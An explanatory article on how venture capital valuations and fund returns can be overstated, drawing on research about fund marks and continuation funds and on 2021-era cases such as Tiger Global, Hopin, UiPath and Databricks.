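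A valuation of $1 billion, which makes a start-up a "unicorn", is especially good publicity. Newcomer's *The Week In Short* (2026) reports that about 250 start-ups had become unicorns in 2026 by late August, compared with 193 in all of 2025. But companies are often still called unicorns after their value drops below $1 billion. The investment firm Industry Ventures found that more than a quarter of active unicorns were worth less than that, going by either the values in funds' accounts or the prices of existing shares.

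Earlier funds gain because they can mark up their stakes, and in a two-price round the lead investor can do so within days. The investor in the example paid $90 million for a stake that is worth $198 million at the second price. The gain is unrealized, and a later buyer may refuse to pay that much.

Employees benefit from working for a well-funded company, and some may be able to sell shares at a good price. But most hold ordinary shares, or options to buy them at a fixed price, and can easily overestimate what these are worth. Around the time of its 2014 funding round, Square issued options to buy shares at $9.11. An employee who subtracted this from the $15.46 investors had paid per share would have valued each option at about $6.35. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that it was worth $2.85. At the $9 listing price, an employee would have gained nothing by using it.

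Outside buyers can make the same mistake. A website once offered ordinary shares in Wish, an online shopping company, at a 20.6% discount to the price recent investors had paid for preferred shares. If Wish had sold for $750 million, those investors would have got their money back, while buyers of the ordinary shares would have received nothing.

A very high valuation can put off the job candidates it is meant to attract, and some have become more careful. Fortune (2024) spoke to a recruiter who, when interviewing for a job at an AI start-up, asked to meet its finance and product staff to question them about its fundraising and strategy.

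### Questions to ask about an announced valuation

An outsider can rarely answer all of these questions, but an employee with an offer can ask the company, and a limited partner can ask the fund manager.

| Question | Where to look | How to use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did everyone pay the same price? | The press release may mention stages or "tranches" | Divide the total raised by the total stake sold |
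| What do the newest investors get in a poor sale or listing? | The company's charter, although side agreements may add to it | Work out what an ordinary share would receive at half the headline price |
| How many of the shares actually exist? | The company's finance staff | Leave out shares set aside for future employees |
| What period does the revenue cover? | The small print, or audited accounts | Compare the run rate with the last twelve months' sales |
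| How much of the revenue is likely to last? | Contract lengths, renewals and the names of the largest customers | Remove pilots and one-off fees, and examine sales to other start-ups |
| Has anyone bought ordinary shares recently? | Sales by employees or early investors | Compare that price with the price of the newest preferred share |

Both the valuation and the revenue need checking, because overstating them moves the multiple in opposite directions. Suppose a company announces a $1 billion valuation and a $50 million run rate, a multiple of 20. If the effective valuation is $476 million and only $30 million of the revenue is likely to last, the multiple is about 16. Correcting only the valuation would give 9.5, and correcting only the revenue would give 33, both further from 16 than the announced multiple.

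## Checking reported fund returns against cash paid out

A limited partner sees a company's valuation mostly in the fund's quarterly report, where it is one of the marks used to calculate the fund's TVPI. In a young fund, nearly all of the TVPI can come from marks, so an overstated headline valuation easily leads to an overstated fund return.

### How a manager sets a mark

American accounting rules require funds to report the fair value of their holdings every quarter. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, explain that before 2009 managers could keep a company at its original cost until they chose to revalue it. Managers still have plenty of discretion over which similar businesses, multiples and forecasts to use. Many funds hire outside valuers, but these valuers rely on figures produced by the companies they are valuing.

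For a start-up, the handiest evidence is the price of its last funding round. Suppose investors have paid $100 million into a fund, which spent $20 million on fees and put $10 million into each of eight companies. With every company marked at cost, TVPI is 0.8. One of the eight, in which the fund owns 10%, then sells new shares to another investor for $100 million at a post-money valuation of $500 million. The fund's stake shrinks to 8% but is now worth $40 million at the new price:

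TVPI = ($70 million + $40 million) ÷ $100 million = 1.1

DPI is still zero because the new investor's money went to the company. The company's earlier shareholders can together report a $300 million gain from the round, even though they received no cash from it.

The higher mark may well be right, but the new shares often have stronger protections than the old ones, as the work on unicorns' charters showed, and many investors ignore the difference. Agarwal, Barber and colleagues examined 334 kinds of shares in 199 private companies between 2010 and 2018 in *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*. After a new round, mutual funds marked about 60% of the older shares at exactly the new price.

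Mutual funds have to publish their holdings, which makes it possible to see how much honest valuers can disagree. The Wall Street Journal (2015) found 12 start-ups, including Uber and Dropbox, that different fund managers valued differently on the same date, in one case by a factor of more than two. In the larger data set, Agarwal and colleagues compared valuations of the same class of shares on the same date, which rules out differences in contract terms. The average spread between fund companies, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average price, was 9.6%. In one case in ten, the spread exceeded 24.8%, equivalent to one fund valuing a share at about $16.50 and another at $23.50.

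These gaps need not come from manipulation. In the version published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues found that fund companies with larger private holdings or better access to information updated their marks more often. Mutual fund managers also don't raise a new ten-year fund every few years, so their disagreements show how much room there is for judgement even without that incentive. SaaStr, a website for software founders, published one investor's side of a case where that incentive was present. After an acquisition paid for in shares, the investor reported writing a stake down to zero, while a co-investor who was raising a fund doubled the mark on the same deal from $15 million to $30 million.

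Venture marks can also be too low. Barber and Yasuda (2015), in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, found that when a venture fund paid out a dollar, the reported value of its holdings fell by only 44 cents on average. Managers had apparently been valuing the companies they sold at less than half of what buyers paid. But managers mostly sell their successes, so this is weak evidence about the marks on the companies they keep.

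### Raising the next fund before the exits

Barber and Yasuda's data cover 450 venture and 425 buyout funds raised between 1993 and 2009. The median fund in the data had paid out nothing after two and a half years, and some venture managers were already raising their next fund by then.

Barber and Yasuda ranked each fund by TVPI against others of the same vintage. At any given age, venture managers in the top quarter raised their next fund at 4.5 times the rate of managers in the bottom quarter. Managers in the second quarter did so at 4.1 times the bottom-quarter rate, so being above the median mattered most. The median venture fund had a TVPI of 1.04, so a single markup that added 0.3, like the one in the example, could lift a fund past many of its rivals. An earlier top-quarter fund gave venture managers no reliable advantage once Barber and Yasuda accounted for the current fund's rank.

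Funds look their best when the manager's next fund starts. In that quarter, the average venture fund's rank was 6.2 percentile points above its own lifetime average. An innocent explanation is that managers raise money after selling a company well. Barber and Yasuda found that this accounts for much of the peak, since it was highest in funds that had sold a lot. Among managers who had sold little, some of the peak remained for those who were also small, new and without a past success, but established managers showed none.

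### Bad news that arrives after the new fund closes

If managers delay write-downs while raising a fund, the losses should appear afterwards. In *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay*, Chakraborty and Ewens (2018) studied individual venture investments and found that write-offs doubled after the firm's next fund closed. Managers also put more money into their weaker companies. The delay cost limited partners money and occurred at firms with both long and short track records.

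Older funds have more failures than young ones, so the comparison has to allow for age. The study's appendix, which covers 3,936 companies and 1,118 funds, makes this adjustment year by year. In most versions, the write-off rate then rises by 30% to 40% after the new fund closes. The rate rose by about 70% for companies whose investors had either all closed their new funds or all not yet done so, and hardly changed for the others. That pattern makes sense if closing a start-up requires several funds to agree, any of which may want to avoid a public failure.

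Chakraborty and Ewens found little evidence that companies were more likely to raise money at higher valuations before their investors' new funds closed. So when venture capital managers overstate returns, their usual method may be to leave a failing company at its old value for another year, which doesn't require falsely raising any valuation.

Barber and Yasuda tested the same idea with whole funds. After managers started a new fund, markdowns in their existing venture funds grew by about $125 for every $10,000 investors had committed, and the odds of a markdown in any quarter rose by 13%. The increase came from little-known managers with few exits. Barber and Yasuda also estimated how a buyer would have done by buying into the old fund at its reported value during the fundraising and holding until the end. In buyout funds, this buyer did about 5 percentage points worse than usual, or 11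 points worse with a little-known manager. The estimates for venture funds also showed the buyer doing worse, but they were too imprecise to be strong evidence.

In Duke University's *Private Equity Valuation Management During Fundraising* (2022), Brian Baik tests which assumptions managers stretch. Baik divided funds' reported values by their companies' sales and by their operating earnings before depreciation to get the multiples that managers were implicitly using. While managers with weak reputations were raising money, their sales multiples rose by 22.7% and their earnings multiples by 18.2%. Managers with strong reputations lowered theirs. A 22.7% increase would take a start-up with $50 million of revenue from 20 times revenue to 24.5 times, adding $227 million to its value with no change in revenue.

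Companies owned by low-reputation buyout managers also showed signs of inflated earnings, such as unusually large accounting adjustments or apparent overproduction to lower the cost of each item sold. A buyout manager controls the board and can order these practices. Venture managers usually own minority stakes in companies with no earnings, so they can change the valuation multiple more easily than the earnings.

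### Whether investors see through it

Brown and colleagues take a much more favourable view. Their data cover 1,074 venture and 997 buyout funds, more than twice Barber and Yasuda's sample. When managers raised another fund, the old fund's returns slowed afterwards but on average stayed ahead of the stock market. The suspicious pattern, in which reported performance rises and then reverses, appeared in funds whose managers never raised another. A fund whose performance against the market later fell was roughly 8 to 12 percentage points less likely to have had a successor. Large payouts to investors made a rise in reported returns more persuasive.

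Brown and colleagues conclude that overstating returns has not worked on average. They think good managers have a reason to understate returns, because low valuations protect them from looking like cheats if their luck turns, and they find signs that the top funds do this. They also object that write-offs made after a manager raises a new fund have innocent causes, since managers learn over time which companies will fail and may give the new fund more of their attention. Chakraborty and Ewens tested whether managers were too busy with the new fund and concluded that this could not explain their results.

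The finding that inflating valuations fails to help weak managers raise another fund is less secure than the finding that they inflate them. Nobody can observe most failed attempts to raise a fund, so Brown and colleagues had to assume that these took place about three years before a fund's last report. Investors may also have turned managers down because their companies were visibly poor, without realizing that the valuations were too high. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 limited partners in which over 90% calculated a manager's past performance themselves, but only 30% used their own valuations of unsold companies.

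Baik found that high multiples during fundraising did not help managers raise money, but high multiples at other times did. Some ways of making the companies' earnings look better also helped, though it is unclear which. The 2022 summary attributes the effect to accounting adjustments, whereas Baik's doctoral thesis, *Private equity fund valuation management during fundraising*, attributes it to changes to the business itself.

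Niklas Huether's *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) offers another explanation for the peak. Huether followed individual companies across 2,451 investments by 121 American buyout funds and found no inflated marks. The losses came from deals made in the last year before fundraising, when managers with weak reputations hurried to spend what was left of the old fund and overpaid by about 35%. For investors, this is hardly better than misreporting, and it means that fundraising can raise the prices managers actually pay. All of the deals were buyouts, so the study doesn't show whether venture managers do the same with AI companies.

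There is good evidence that some managers make their results look better than they are while raising money, but only weak evidence that most of them benefit from it. The largest venture firms, which lead many of the biggest AI rounds, probably have the least need to do this. The main reason to suspect that they do it anyway is Chakraborty and Ewens' finding that experienced firms also delay bad news.

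### Testing one fund's reported return

Take an eight-year-old fund that reports a TVPI of 2.0 and a DPI of 0.3. For every dollar paid in, investors have received 30 cents and the manager says that the remaining companies are worth $1.70. The marks could fall by

(2.0 − 1.0) ÷ (2.0 − 0.3) = 59%

before investors lost money. In a fund with the same TVPI and a DPI of 1.2, they could go to zero.

A DPI of 0.3 is low for that age, but it is less unusual than it used to be. *Selling to Yourself* (Abuzov, Gornall and colleagues, 2025) reports that a dollar invested in private equity in 1994 left about 20 cents in unsold companies ten years later, compared with 68 cents for a dollar invested in 2014. Comparing a fund with others of its vintage is therefore fair to the manager, but the whole vintage may have paid out little cash.

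The next step is to find out when an outsider last paid for shares in each large holding. At the end of 2025, the average unicorn had gone more than two and a half years without a new price, according to *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and Hu, 2026). The report estimates that companies that last raised money in 2021 are now worth 68.2% less than they were at that round, on average. The discount is 52.1% for 2022 and 19.4% for 2023. These averages come from PitchBook's own valuation model, so they can help raise questions about a company but can't replace its accounts. Listings give the estimates some support, since 14 of the 17 unicorns that went public in 2025 did so below an earlier private valuation.

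A recent price still needs a correction if the fund holds older shares with weaker protections. The table uses an assumed correction of 15%, though the right figure depends on the company's charter.

| Part of the fund | Reported, per dollar paid in | Adjustment | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already paid out | $0.30 | None | $0.30 |
| AI company priced three months ago | $1.00 | 15% off for older shares | $0.85 |
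| Software company last priced in 2021 | $0.50 | 68% off for an old price | $0.16 |
| New investments, held at cost | $0.20 | None | $0.20 |
| Total (TVPI) | $2.00 | | $1.51 |

Old prices matter less for the most valuable AI companies, which raise money often. Stanford and colleagues estimate that all American unicorns are worth a total of $4.4 trillion, only 6% below the $4.7 trillion implied by their last reported prices, because ten companies make up half of the total. For a fund whose value rests on one of those ten, the harder question is whether the latest buyers paid too much, which correcting the marks cannot show.

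Secondary sales, in which one investor sells an existing stake to another, provide an outside check. Mercer Capital, a valuation firm, cites an average discount to reported value of 23% for stakes in venture funds in 2025, against 7% for buyout funds. At a 23% discount, the $1.70 would sell for $1.31, and the investor would end up with $1.61 for each dollar paid in. Taking this discount off the adjusted figures in the table would be wrong, because buyers have presumably already allowed for old prices. Part of the discount also compensates buyers for holding a stake that is hard to resell, and the sellers may be those who most need cash.

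The date of a sale matters too. The law firm Cooley explains that buyers and sellers usually quote prices as a percentage of the fund's value at the end of an earlier quarter. If the fund's reported value has risen by 20% since then, a price of 95% of the old value is 79% of the current one.

A fund that specialises in buying existing investors' stakes in venture funds needs extra checking. Mercer Capital notes that the buyer carries the stake at the same reported value as the fund's other investors. A buyer who pays 77 cents for a dollar of reported value can therefore show a gain of 30% almost at once. The discounted sale was evidence that the stake was worth less than its reported value, but the buyer reports the difference as profit.

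### When the buyer is the same manager's new fund

DPI is harder to inflate than TVPI, but a manager can raise it by selling one or more of a fund's companies to a continuation fund that the same manager sets up and runs. Investors in the old fund can take cash or exchange their share for a stake in the new one. Most of the cash comes from firms that specialise in secondary purchases, and the manager earns fees from the new fund.

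If the fund in the table sold its AI company this way for the full $1.00, its DPI would rise from 0.3 to 1.3 while TVPI stayed at 2.0. By that measure, the fund would have gone from returning less than a third of its investors' money to returning all of it. That is true for an investor who took the cash, but one who moved into the new fund still holds the same stake, under a new name and with a new set of fees. A DPI that counts the exchange as a payout therefore overstates what this second investor has received.

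Abuzov and colleagues counted five continuation funds in 2018 and 130 in 2024. The 2024 funds bought more than $80 billion of companies, while stock market listings of companies owned by private funds came to $48 billion that year. About 6% of investors in the selling funds choose to stay invested, and the share has been falling. Most of the sellers are buyout funds, partly because a venture fund's minority stake is harder to transfer.

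The price is a concern because the manager acts for both seller and buyer. *Private Equity Continuation Vehicles* (Ivashina, Mayer and Phalippou, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that the price can be too high or too low. If one more exit would earn the manager carried interest in the old fund, the manager has a reason to sell a poor company to the new fund for too much. If the old fund will not pay carried interest anyway, the manager loses nothing by selling a good company too cheaply, and then earns carried interest in the new fund as the value recovers. Investors who take cash bear the loss from the low price. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi Investment Council sued the Energy & Minerals Group, alleging an undervalued sale of this kind.

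Buyers try to limit the first problem by making the manager reinvest all its after-tax carried interest from the sale. Ivashina and colleagues point out that this can worsen the second, because a manager with more money in the new fund gains more from a low price.

The evidence so far is more favorable than the theory might suggest. Abuzov and colleagues found no evidence that managers use continuation funds to offload failed investments. Funds that were already doing well were more likely to set one up, and the median manager's stake doubled from 3% to 6%. Early returns are roughly in line with those of other funds, although these too are based mainly on marks.

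A limited partner can ask the manager for DPI with and without sales to the manager's own funds, and for the price of each sale as a percentage of the previous mark. It can also check whether it has invested in any of the secondary firms that bought the assets. A pension fund can easily be on both sides of a sale, and some of the cash it receives from the old fund is then its own money, less two sets of fees.

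## Applying the checks to the 2021 funding wave

The 2021 boom is recent enough to resemble the AI market, and some of its results are now known. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Most come from NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), but those for money invested come from NVCA's mid-2026 count.

| $ billion | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by US venture funds | 92.9 | 170.0 | 222.7 | 107.4 | 101.9 |
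| Invested in US start-ups | 176.1 | 358.6 | 236.6 | 166.2 | 215.2 |
| Paid out to limited partners, minus what they paid in | +5.5 | −8.2 | −50.1 | −39.3 | −62.4 |

Investment doubled in 2021 while the number of deals rose 39%, to about 19,700. The average deal therefore grew by almost half, from $12.4 million to $18.2 million.

Limited partners could afford this because older funds were paying out. In 2021 they put $166.8 billion into venture funds and received $158.6 billion. Payouts then fell, and from 2022 to 2024 limited partners received about $152 billion less than they paid in, according to the *Yearbook*'s yearly figures. The *Yearbook*'s summary gives the shortfall as $322 billion, but that is the total they paid in.

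Fundraising peaked in 2022, a year after investment did. Funds of $1 billion or more raised $117.5 billion that year, over twice as much as in 2021. NVCA counts a fund in the year it closes, and some had begun investing months before, so part of this money reached companies during the boom. The rest came too late to have pushed up prices in 2021. Managers could still show investors high marks, which probably helped considerably in raising it.

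Valuations rose at every stage. PitchBook's *2021 Annual US VC Valuations Report* (2022) gives median valuations before the new money is added. The seed-stage median rose 34% to $9.4 million, and the early-stage median (series A and B) rose 50% to $45 million. The late-stage median was $107.5 million, but a few very large rounds raised the average to $753 million. Investors valued companies at $200 million or more in 231 early-stage rounds, up from 65 in 2020. Early-stage companies that raised money again did so at an average of 4.9 times their previous valuation, compared with yearly averages of 2.4 to 3.0 times over the previous five years.

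PitchBook rejects the common explanation that more money was chasing fewer deals, because the number of early-stage rounds also reached a record. Investors may still have competed fiercely for those deals, since the money grew much faster than the number of companies receiving it.

Investors also accepted weak contract terms. Only 9.1% of deals, the lowest proportion on record, let them take their money back in a sale and then share in the rest, and almost none promised them more than their original investment back. Gornall and Strebulaev's correction for contract terms would therefore have lowered a typical 2021 valuation much less than it lowered Square's, though the price itself could still have been far too high.

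Listed software companies were expensive too. At the 2021 peak, the median company was worth roughly 17 times its yearly revenue. By the end of 2022, that had fallen to about 6 times.

Private prices took longer to adjust, partly because many companies avoided setting new ones. NVCA found that 41% of unicorns at the end of 2025 had not raised money since at least 2022. On Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, shares in companies that last raised money between 2020 and 2022 traded at median discounts of 33.6% to 61.5%, according to Stanford and colleagues.

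These discounts and PitchBook's estimate that companies last priced in 2021 have lost 68% of their value both make the investors of 2021 look worse as a group than they were. Companies that did well after 2021 usually raised money again at a higher price, and so dropped out of the sample.

### Investors from outside venture capital

Hedge funds, mutual funds, sovereign wealth funds and other outsiders took part in 5,229 American start-up deals in 2021. Those deals were worth $255.1 billion, double the previous record and 77% of the start-up funding PitchBook counted at the time. The $255.1 billion covers whole rounds, including the shares that venture firms bought.

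Late-stage rounds with an outside investor had a median valuation of $200 million, compared with $45 million for rounds without one. Much of this gap probably exists because outsiders look for large companies. The early-stage rounds without an outside investor are more informative. Their median valuation still rose 62%, to almost $40 million. Outsiders didn't set those prices directly, though venture firms may have paid more because they expected an outsider to buy in the next round.

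Investors from outside venture capital also left faster. By NVCA's count, 25,969 investors of all kinds backed at least one American start-up in 2021, and 13,634 did in 2025. The number of venture firms, including corporate ones, fell by 26%, and the number of other investors fell by 58%.

### Tiger Global

The best known of the outsiders was Tiger Global, a New York hedge fund firm that Chase Coleman founded in 2001. It had invested in private companies for years through separate funds that work much like venture funds. Its 2020 fund had $3.75 billion, and two more followed in 2021, one of $6.65 billion and one of $12.7 billion.

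Tiger put at least $19 billion into private technology companies in 19 months, according to The Information. Fortune (2023) reported that Tiger had never made more than 30 private investments in a quarter before the end of 2020, but made 133 in its peak quarter. Its managers had told investors that they wanted to make their "investment flywheel spin faster", according to Kate Clark of The Information.

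Business Insider's *How Tiger Global threw out the venture-capital rulebook and bulldozed the competition* counted 335 Tiger Global investments in 2021, more than Andreessen Horowitz made. Founders said they liked that Tiger moved fast and rarely took a board seat. According to The Generalist, a business newsletter, Tiger could make roughly a deal a day because it paid consultancies such as Bain to help find and check companies, and because it was willing to accept lower returns than other investors.

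Accepting a lower return can justify a much higher price. Suppose that two investors both expect a company to sell for $1 billion in five years. One wants 25% a year and the other is content with 15%:

$1,000 million ÷ 1.25⁵ = $328 million  
$1,000 million ÷ 1.15⁵ = $497 million

The second investor can pay 52% more without being more optimistic about the company. If Tiger's investors understood this trade-off, founders simply got cheaper capital. The risk was that Tiger left itself less room for error while making decisions faster.

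The bargain also suited the manager. At 2% a year, the two 2021 funds would pay $387 million annually, compared with $75 million for the 2020 fund. (Tiger's actual terms may differ.)

But Tiger's partners had a lot of their own money at stake. When the firm set out to raise at least $10 billion for the larger fund, it expected $1 billion to come from its own team, according to Institutional Investor's *Tiger Global Sets Plans for Another Private Fund*. That would be about 8% of the final $12.7 billion, nearly five times the usual share. A firm that only wanted fees would have had no reason to put in so much. The partners seem to have believed in the strategy, so their incentives and their judgement both supported raising a large fund. An outsider can't tell from the fund's size which mattered more.

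The larger fund made most of its investments near the market's peak. Its paper loss grew from 8% in June 2022 to 11% in September and 20% in December, as Woo reported in *Tiger Global Management's $12.7 Billion Venture Fund Records 20% Loss*. In September 2023 the loss was 18%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tiger Global's Biggest Venture Fund Has 18% Loss After Markdowns* (2023). By then Tiger had marked down Superhuman, an AI email company, by 45% and the search engine DuckDuckGo by 72%.

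Meanwhile, Tiger's main hedge fund, which held mostly listed shares, had lost 52% by the middle of 2022. Parmar reported for Bloomberg that the firm lowered its management fees after that loss. The contrast suggests that private valuations were slow to reflect the fall in share prices. But the two funds are not directly comparable, because the venture fund held different companies and could make some of its investments after prices had dropped.

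Tiger has since sold its stakes in more than 85 of the fund's companies, freeing over $1 billion for its favourites, such as ByteDance and Revolut. If those sales raised little more than that, they averaged about $12 million each, a small sum for a fund of this size. Hedgeweek's *Tiger Global resets VC ambitions*, citing Bloomberg, adds that Tiger made only nine new investments in 2025 and was seeking about $2.2 billion for its next fund. deBoer-Jones reports in *Tiger Global Makes Just Nine New Investments In 2025* that Tiger expected its own team to be the largest investor in that fund.

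In a letter to investors, Tiger said that its first ten private funds, all smaller than $3 billion, had together returned 23% a year. This supports the view that the firm's funds grew too large for its method. But Tiger had an incentive to cite this record because it was raising a small fund, and the ten earlier funds invested when prices were lower.

Tiger also made one of its best investments during the same boom. In 2021 it put $150 million into OpenAI at a valuation of $15.7 billion, and it has bought more since. By October 2026 OpenAI was discussing a round at $1.4 trillion, which would bring Tiger's paper gain to about $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Tiger Global set for $5bn paper gain from early OpenAI investment*. An 18% loss on the whole $12.7 billion fund would be $2.3 billion. So one small purchase in 2021 may be worth more than the largest fund had lost on paper, which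 fits Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's finding that booms produce more failures and larger successes.

OpenAI's valuation would have risen 89-fold, enough to turn $150 million into $13 billion if Tiger's percentage stake had stayed the same. The estimated gain is much smaller even though Tiger bought more shares, so dilution has probably reduced the gain substantially.

Tiger managed about $60 billion in October 2026, down from around $100 billion at its peak. Its newest fully raised venture fund, which has $2.2 billion and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reported an annual return of 44% after fees as of June 2026. Most of that return depends on the prices of a few AI companies that have not yet listed. Technology shares sold off in October because investors worried about AI spending, and Tiger's main hedge fund lost 8.5% that month, erasing nearly all its gains for the year, according to Hedgeweek's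 *Tiger Global, Whale Rock and D1 suffer losses in October AI selloff*.

### Three companies bought at 2021 prices

Hopin ran online events, UiPath sells software that automates office work, and Databricks sells software for storing and analysing data. All three raised money in 2021 at very high multiples.

| | Hopin | UiPath | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in 2021 | $7.75 billion | $35 billion in February, about $29 billion at its April listing | $38 billion |
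| Revenue then | About $100 million a year, recurring | $608 million in the year to January 2021 | Run rate of about $600 million |
| Cash flow then | Not announced | $29 million from operations | Not announced |
| Later price | Events business sold in 2023 for $15 million, plus up to $35 million | About $8 billion in January 2025 | $134 billion in December 2025 |
| Revenue later | Not announced | $1.43 billion in the year to January 2025 | Run rate above $4.8 billion |
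| Cash flow later | Not announced | About $320 million from operations | Positive free cash flow over the previous year |

Investors valued Hopin at nearly 78 times its recurring revenue. The company had launched just before the pandemic, and demand for online events soared when people couldn't hold them in person. Most of that demand didn't last. The communications company RingCentral bought the events business two years later for less than 1% of Hopin's peak valuation. Hopin also owned StreamYard, a live video business that it sold separately, so its investors lost less than that comparison implies.

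UiPath's business did well. Its revenue more than doubled in four years and its cash from operations rose about elevenfold, yet the company lost more than 70% of its value after listing. Its valuation multiple had fallen from 48 to less than 6:

0.28 (change in value) = 2.35 (revenue growth) × 0.12 (change in multiple)

An investor who had predicted UiPath's revenue perfectly would still have lost money by assuming that later buyers would pay the same multiple. A quick resale offered the February investors little protection, because the company listed at a lower valuation two months later.

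Databricks' multiple fell too, from 63 to 28, but its revenue grew eightfold:

3.5 (change in value) = 8 (revenue growth) × 0.44 (change in multiple)

Databricks' last known valuation was still $134 billion at the end of June 2026, according to NVCA. Its 2021 investors have made less than 3.5 times their money if they bought no more shares, because the company has since issued many new shares. Even without that dilution, their return would be below the 4.4 times that the $1 billion fund in the earlier example needs on average. The return is also an estimate, since Databricks had not listed.

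Three cases illustrate how investments at high prices can turn out, but not how often each outcome happens. They also show that a multiple of around 60 wasn't enough to identify the better investments in 2021. Databricks started with a higher multiple than UiPath and was the better investment.

### What investors in 2021 funds have received

Carta's *Should investors be concerned about 2021 venture funds?* found that only 25% of 2021-vintage funds had begun to pay out by the end of September 2025. Even a fund at the 90th percentile had a DPI of 0.12. The equivalent figure for 2022 funds was 0.09.

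These funds have been slow to pay out, even for their age. Stanford and colleagues report that more than half of venture funds have historically paid out something by around their fourth year, compared with roughly 30% or less of funds that began in 2021 or later.

The newest figures come from AngelList, a company that runs investment funds for their managers. Othman (2026), in *Fund Benchmarks*, gives the median 2021 fund a TVPI of 1.12 on July 1, 2026. If investors had paid in everything five years earlier, that would be a return of about 2% a year. They paid in gradually, so the true rate is somewhat higher. If the median fund has distributed nothing, its marks could fall by only

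(1.12 − 1) ÷ 1.12 = 11%

before investors were losing money. Othman had earlier raised the possibility that 2021 would be the first vintage since 2000 in which the typical fund lost money. The median has since risen, which makes that less likely.

The best 2021 funds also trail the best funds from other recent years. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026) reports that, as of the first quarter of 2026, the top tenth of funds had returned more than 20% a year after fees in every vintage from 2017 to 2024 except 2021.

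Comparing funds at the same age seems the fairest test. The 2021 funds do badly on it, partly because the boom raised the valuations of the funds they are compared with. In PitchBook's data, funds that began between 2010 and 2016 reached an average TVPI of about 2.0 by their sixth year. In AngelList's data, the median 2017 fund, at a little under five years old, had reached nearly 4 in March 2022, when the 2017 funds valued their companies at boom prices. Their median TVPI has since fallen by about a quarter, and the median 2017 fund has paid out only 34 cents per dollar.

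Investors in the 2021 vintage may wait a long time for cash, if older funds are a guide. The median 2019 fund on AngelList had a DPI of 0.15 after seven years. On Carta, fewer than a fifth of funds from 2017 and 2018 had returned all the money investors paid in.

Funds from 2021 still have time to recover. Andy Triedman of Theory Ventures, who invests in young AI companies, told Carta that he expected a number of major exits within a couple of years. Acquisitions of start-ups on Carta rose by 25% in 2025, though many were of young companies whose sale adds little to a fund's returns. A stake in one of the large AI companies could completely change a fund's result. But about 89% of the funds in Carta's performance data are smaller than $100 million, so these medians are weak evidence about the largest funds, which are more likely to own such stakes.

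### Low interest rates, the pandemic and public prices

The poor returns of the 2021 vintage don't show that managers' pay caused the high prices. Other things also changed in 2020 and 2021, at the right time to have raised prices.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut its interest rate almost to zero in March 2020. It began raising the rate two years later and had taken it above 5% by the middle of 2023. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose from about 1.5% to nearly 4% during 2022 alone. Suppose that buyers of software companies had wanted 9% a year in 2021 and wanted 11.5% a year later. By the formula given earlier, a company whose cash grows by 4.5% a year would lose 36% of its value:

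4.5 (9 − 4.5) ÷ 7 (11.5 − 4.5) = 0.64

If that company's first cash were more than ten years away, each dollar would also lose about 20% from the heavier discounting over the wait, for a total loss of 49%. Most start-ups are like this, so a rise in interest rates can nearly halve their value even if nobody made a mistake.

Listed software multiples fell by about 65%. On these assumptions, interest rates explain a large part of the fall, and something else must have reduced values by a further 31%. The calculation is rough because part of the rise in rates reflected inflation, which also raises companies' future revenue. High prices also don't require low rates. The Federal Reserve's rate was far above zero in the first half of 2026, yet NVCA reports that median valuations had by then passed their 2021 highs at every stage. NVCA attributes the new rise mainly to AI, and the 2021 rise to low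 rates and plentiful money.

Expectations of growth could account for much of the rest. Lockdowns pushed shoppers, office workers and event organisers online within weeks, and investors could reasonably think that some of them would stay. Bankers at Morgan Stanley, writing in Stanford and colleagues' report, say that software companies expected to grow by around 20% a year in 2021, while growth is now roughly 10%. After five years, a company growing at 10% would be 35% smaller than if it had grown at 20%. The slowdown only became fully visible later, so it can't explain the whole fall in prices in 2022, but investors had probably begun to expect it.

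Stock market prices are harder to explain by venture managers' pay. Individuals, index funds and mutual funds bought expensive software shares in 2021, and none of them receive a venture manager's fees and carried interest. They often paid more than private investors had. PitchBook found that the median start-up that listed in the fourth quarter of 2021 was valued at 1.6 times its last private valuation. A venture investor who saw public prices could easily conclude that private shares were cheap.

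There were signs of trouble in 2021. PitchBook's index of recently listed venture-backed companies did much worse than the S&P 500 that year, and UiPath's listing disappointed its latest private investors. But a manager who ignored these signs made the same mistake as many people who were paid in other ways. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments, took part in rounds with a median valuation of $805 million that year. They can buy shares directly without earning a fee from anyone. Their staff may have career reasons to join a popular deal, but those reasons don't come from a venture fund's contract.

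### What pay contracts can explain

The usual venture contract paid managers a 2% annual fee and 20% of profits before, during and after the boom. Because these terms stayed the same, they can't by themselves explain why prices shot up in 2021 and not in 2016, or why they fell in 2022. Managers also had the same contracts in the many years when prices hardly moved. Interest rates, the pandemic and stock market prices all changed when start-up prices did, so they explain the timing much better.

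This objection rules out the claim that pay contracts started the boom, but the contracts may still have made it bigger. A contract that has little effect when money is scarce could have a large effect when limited partners offer a manager three times as much as usual.

Venture capital incentives affect valuations most directly through fund size. A manager paid a percentage of the fund has a reason to accept more money even when good companies are hard to find, and in a boom fees make up more of the manager's expected pay. American venture funds raised $69.9 billion in 2019 and more than three times as much in 2022. If managers had earned only a share of profits, some would probably have turned money away.

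Managers could also gain by investing faster. A manager who invests each fund in 18 months and then raises another could eventually collect fees from six or seven funds at once, instead of the usual three. Carta says that many 2021 funds invested their money very quickly, and the number of new funds on its platform rose by 132% that year. Investing quickly leaves less time to check companies and makes it harder for any one investor to insist on a lower price.

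Larger late-stage funds then gave companies a reason not to sell. According to NVCA, many start-ups raised another private round instead of listing because the money was available, probably at a higher valuation than an exit would have brought. Those companies now have fewer ways to return cash to their investors. An earlier exit would have paid limited partners while prices were high, though at the expense of whoever bought the shares.

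The money could disappear just as quickly. Tiger's leaders had promised $1 billion of their own money to dozens of funds that back very young start-ups. Clark reports in *Why Tiger Global Reneged on Commitments to Fund Other VC Firms* that when that market also weakened, they asked several of the funds' managers to accept less. An early-stage manager who had counted on Tiger both to invest in the fund and to buy into its companies' next rounds would have faced two shortfalls.

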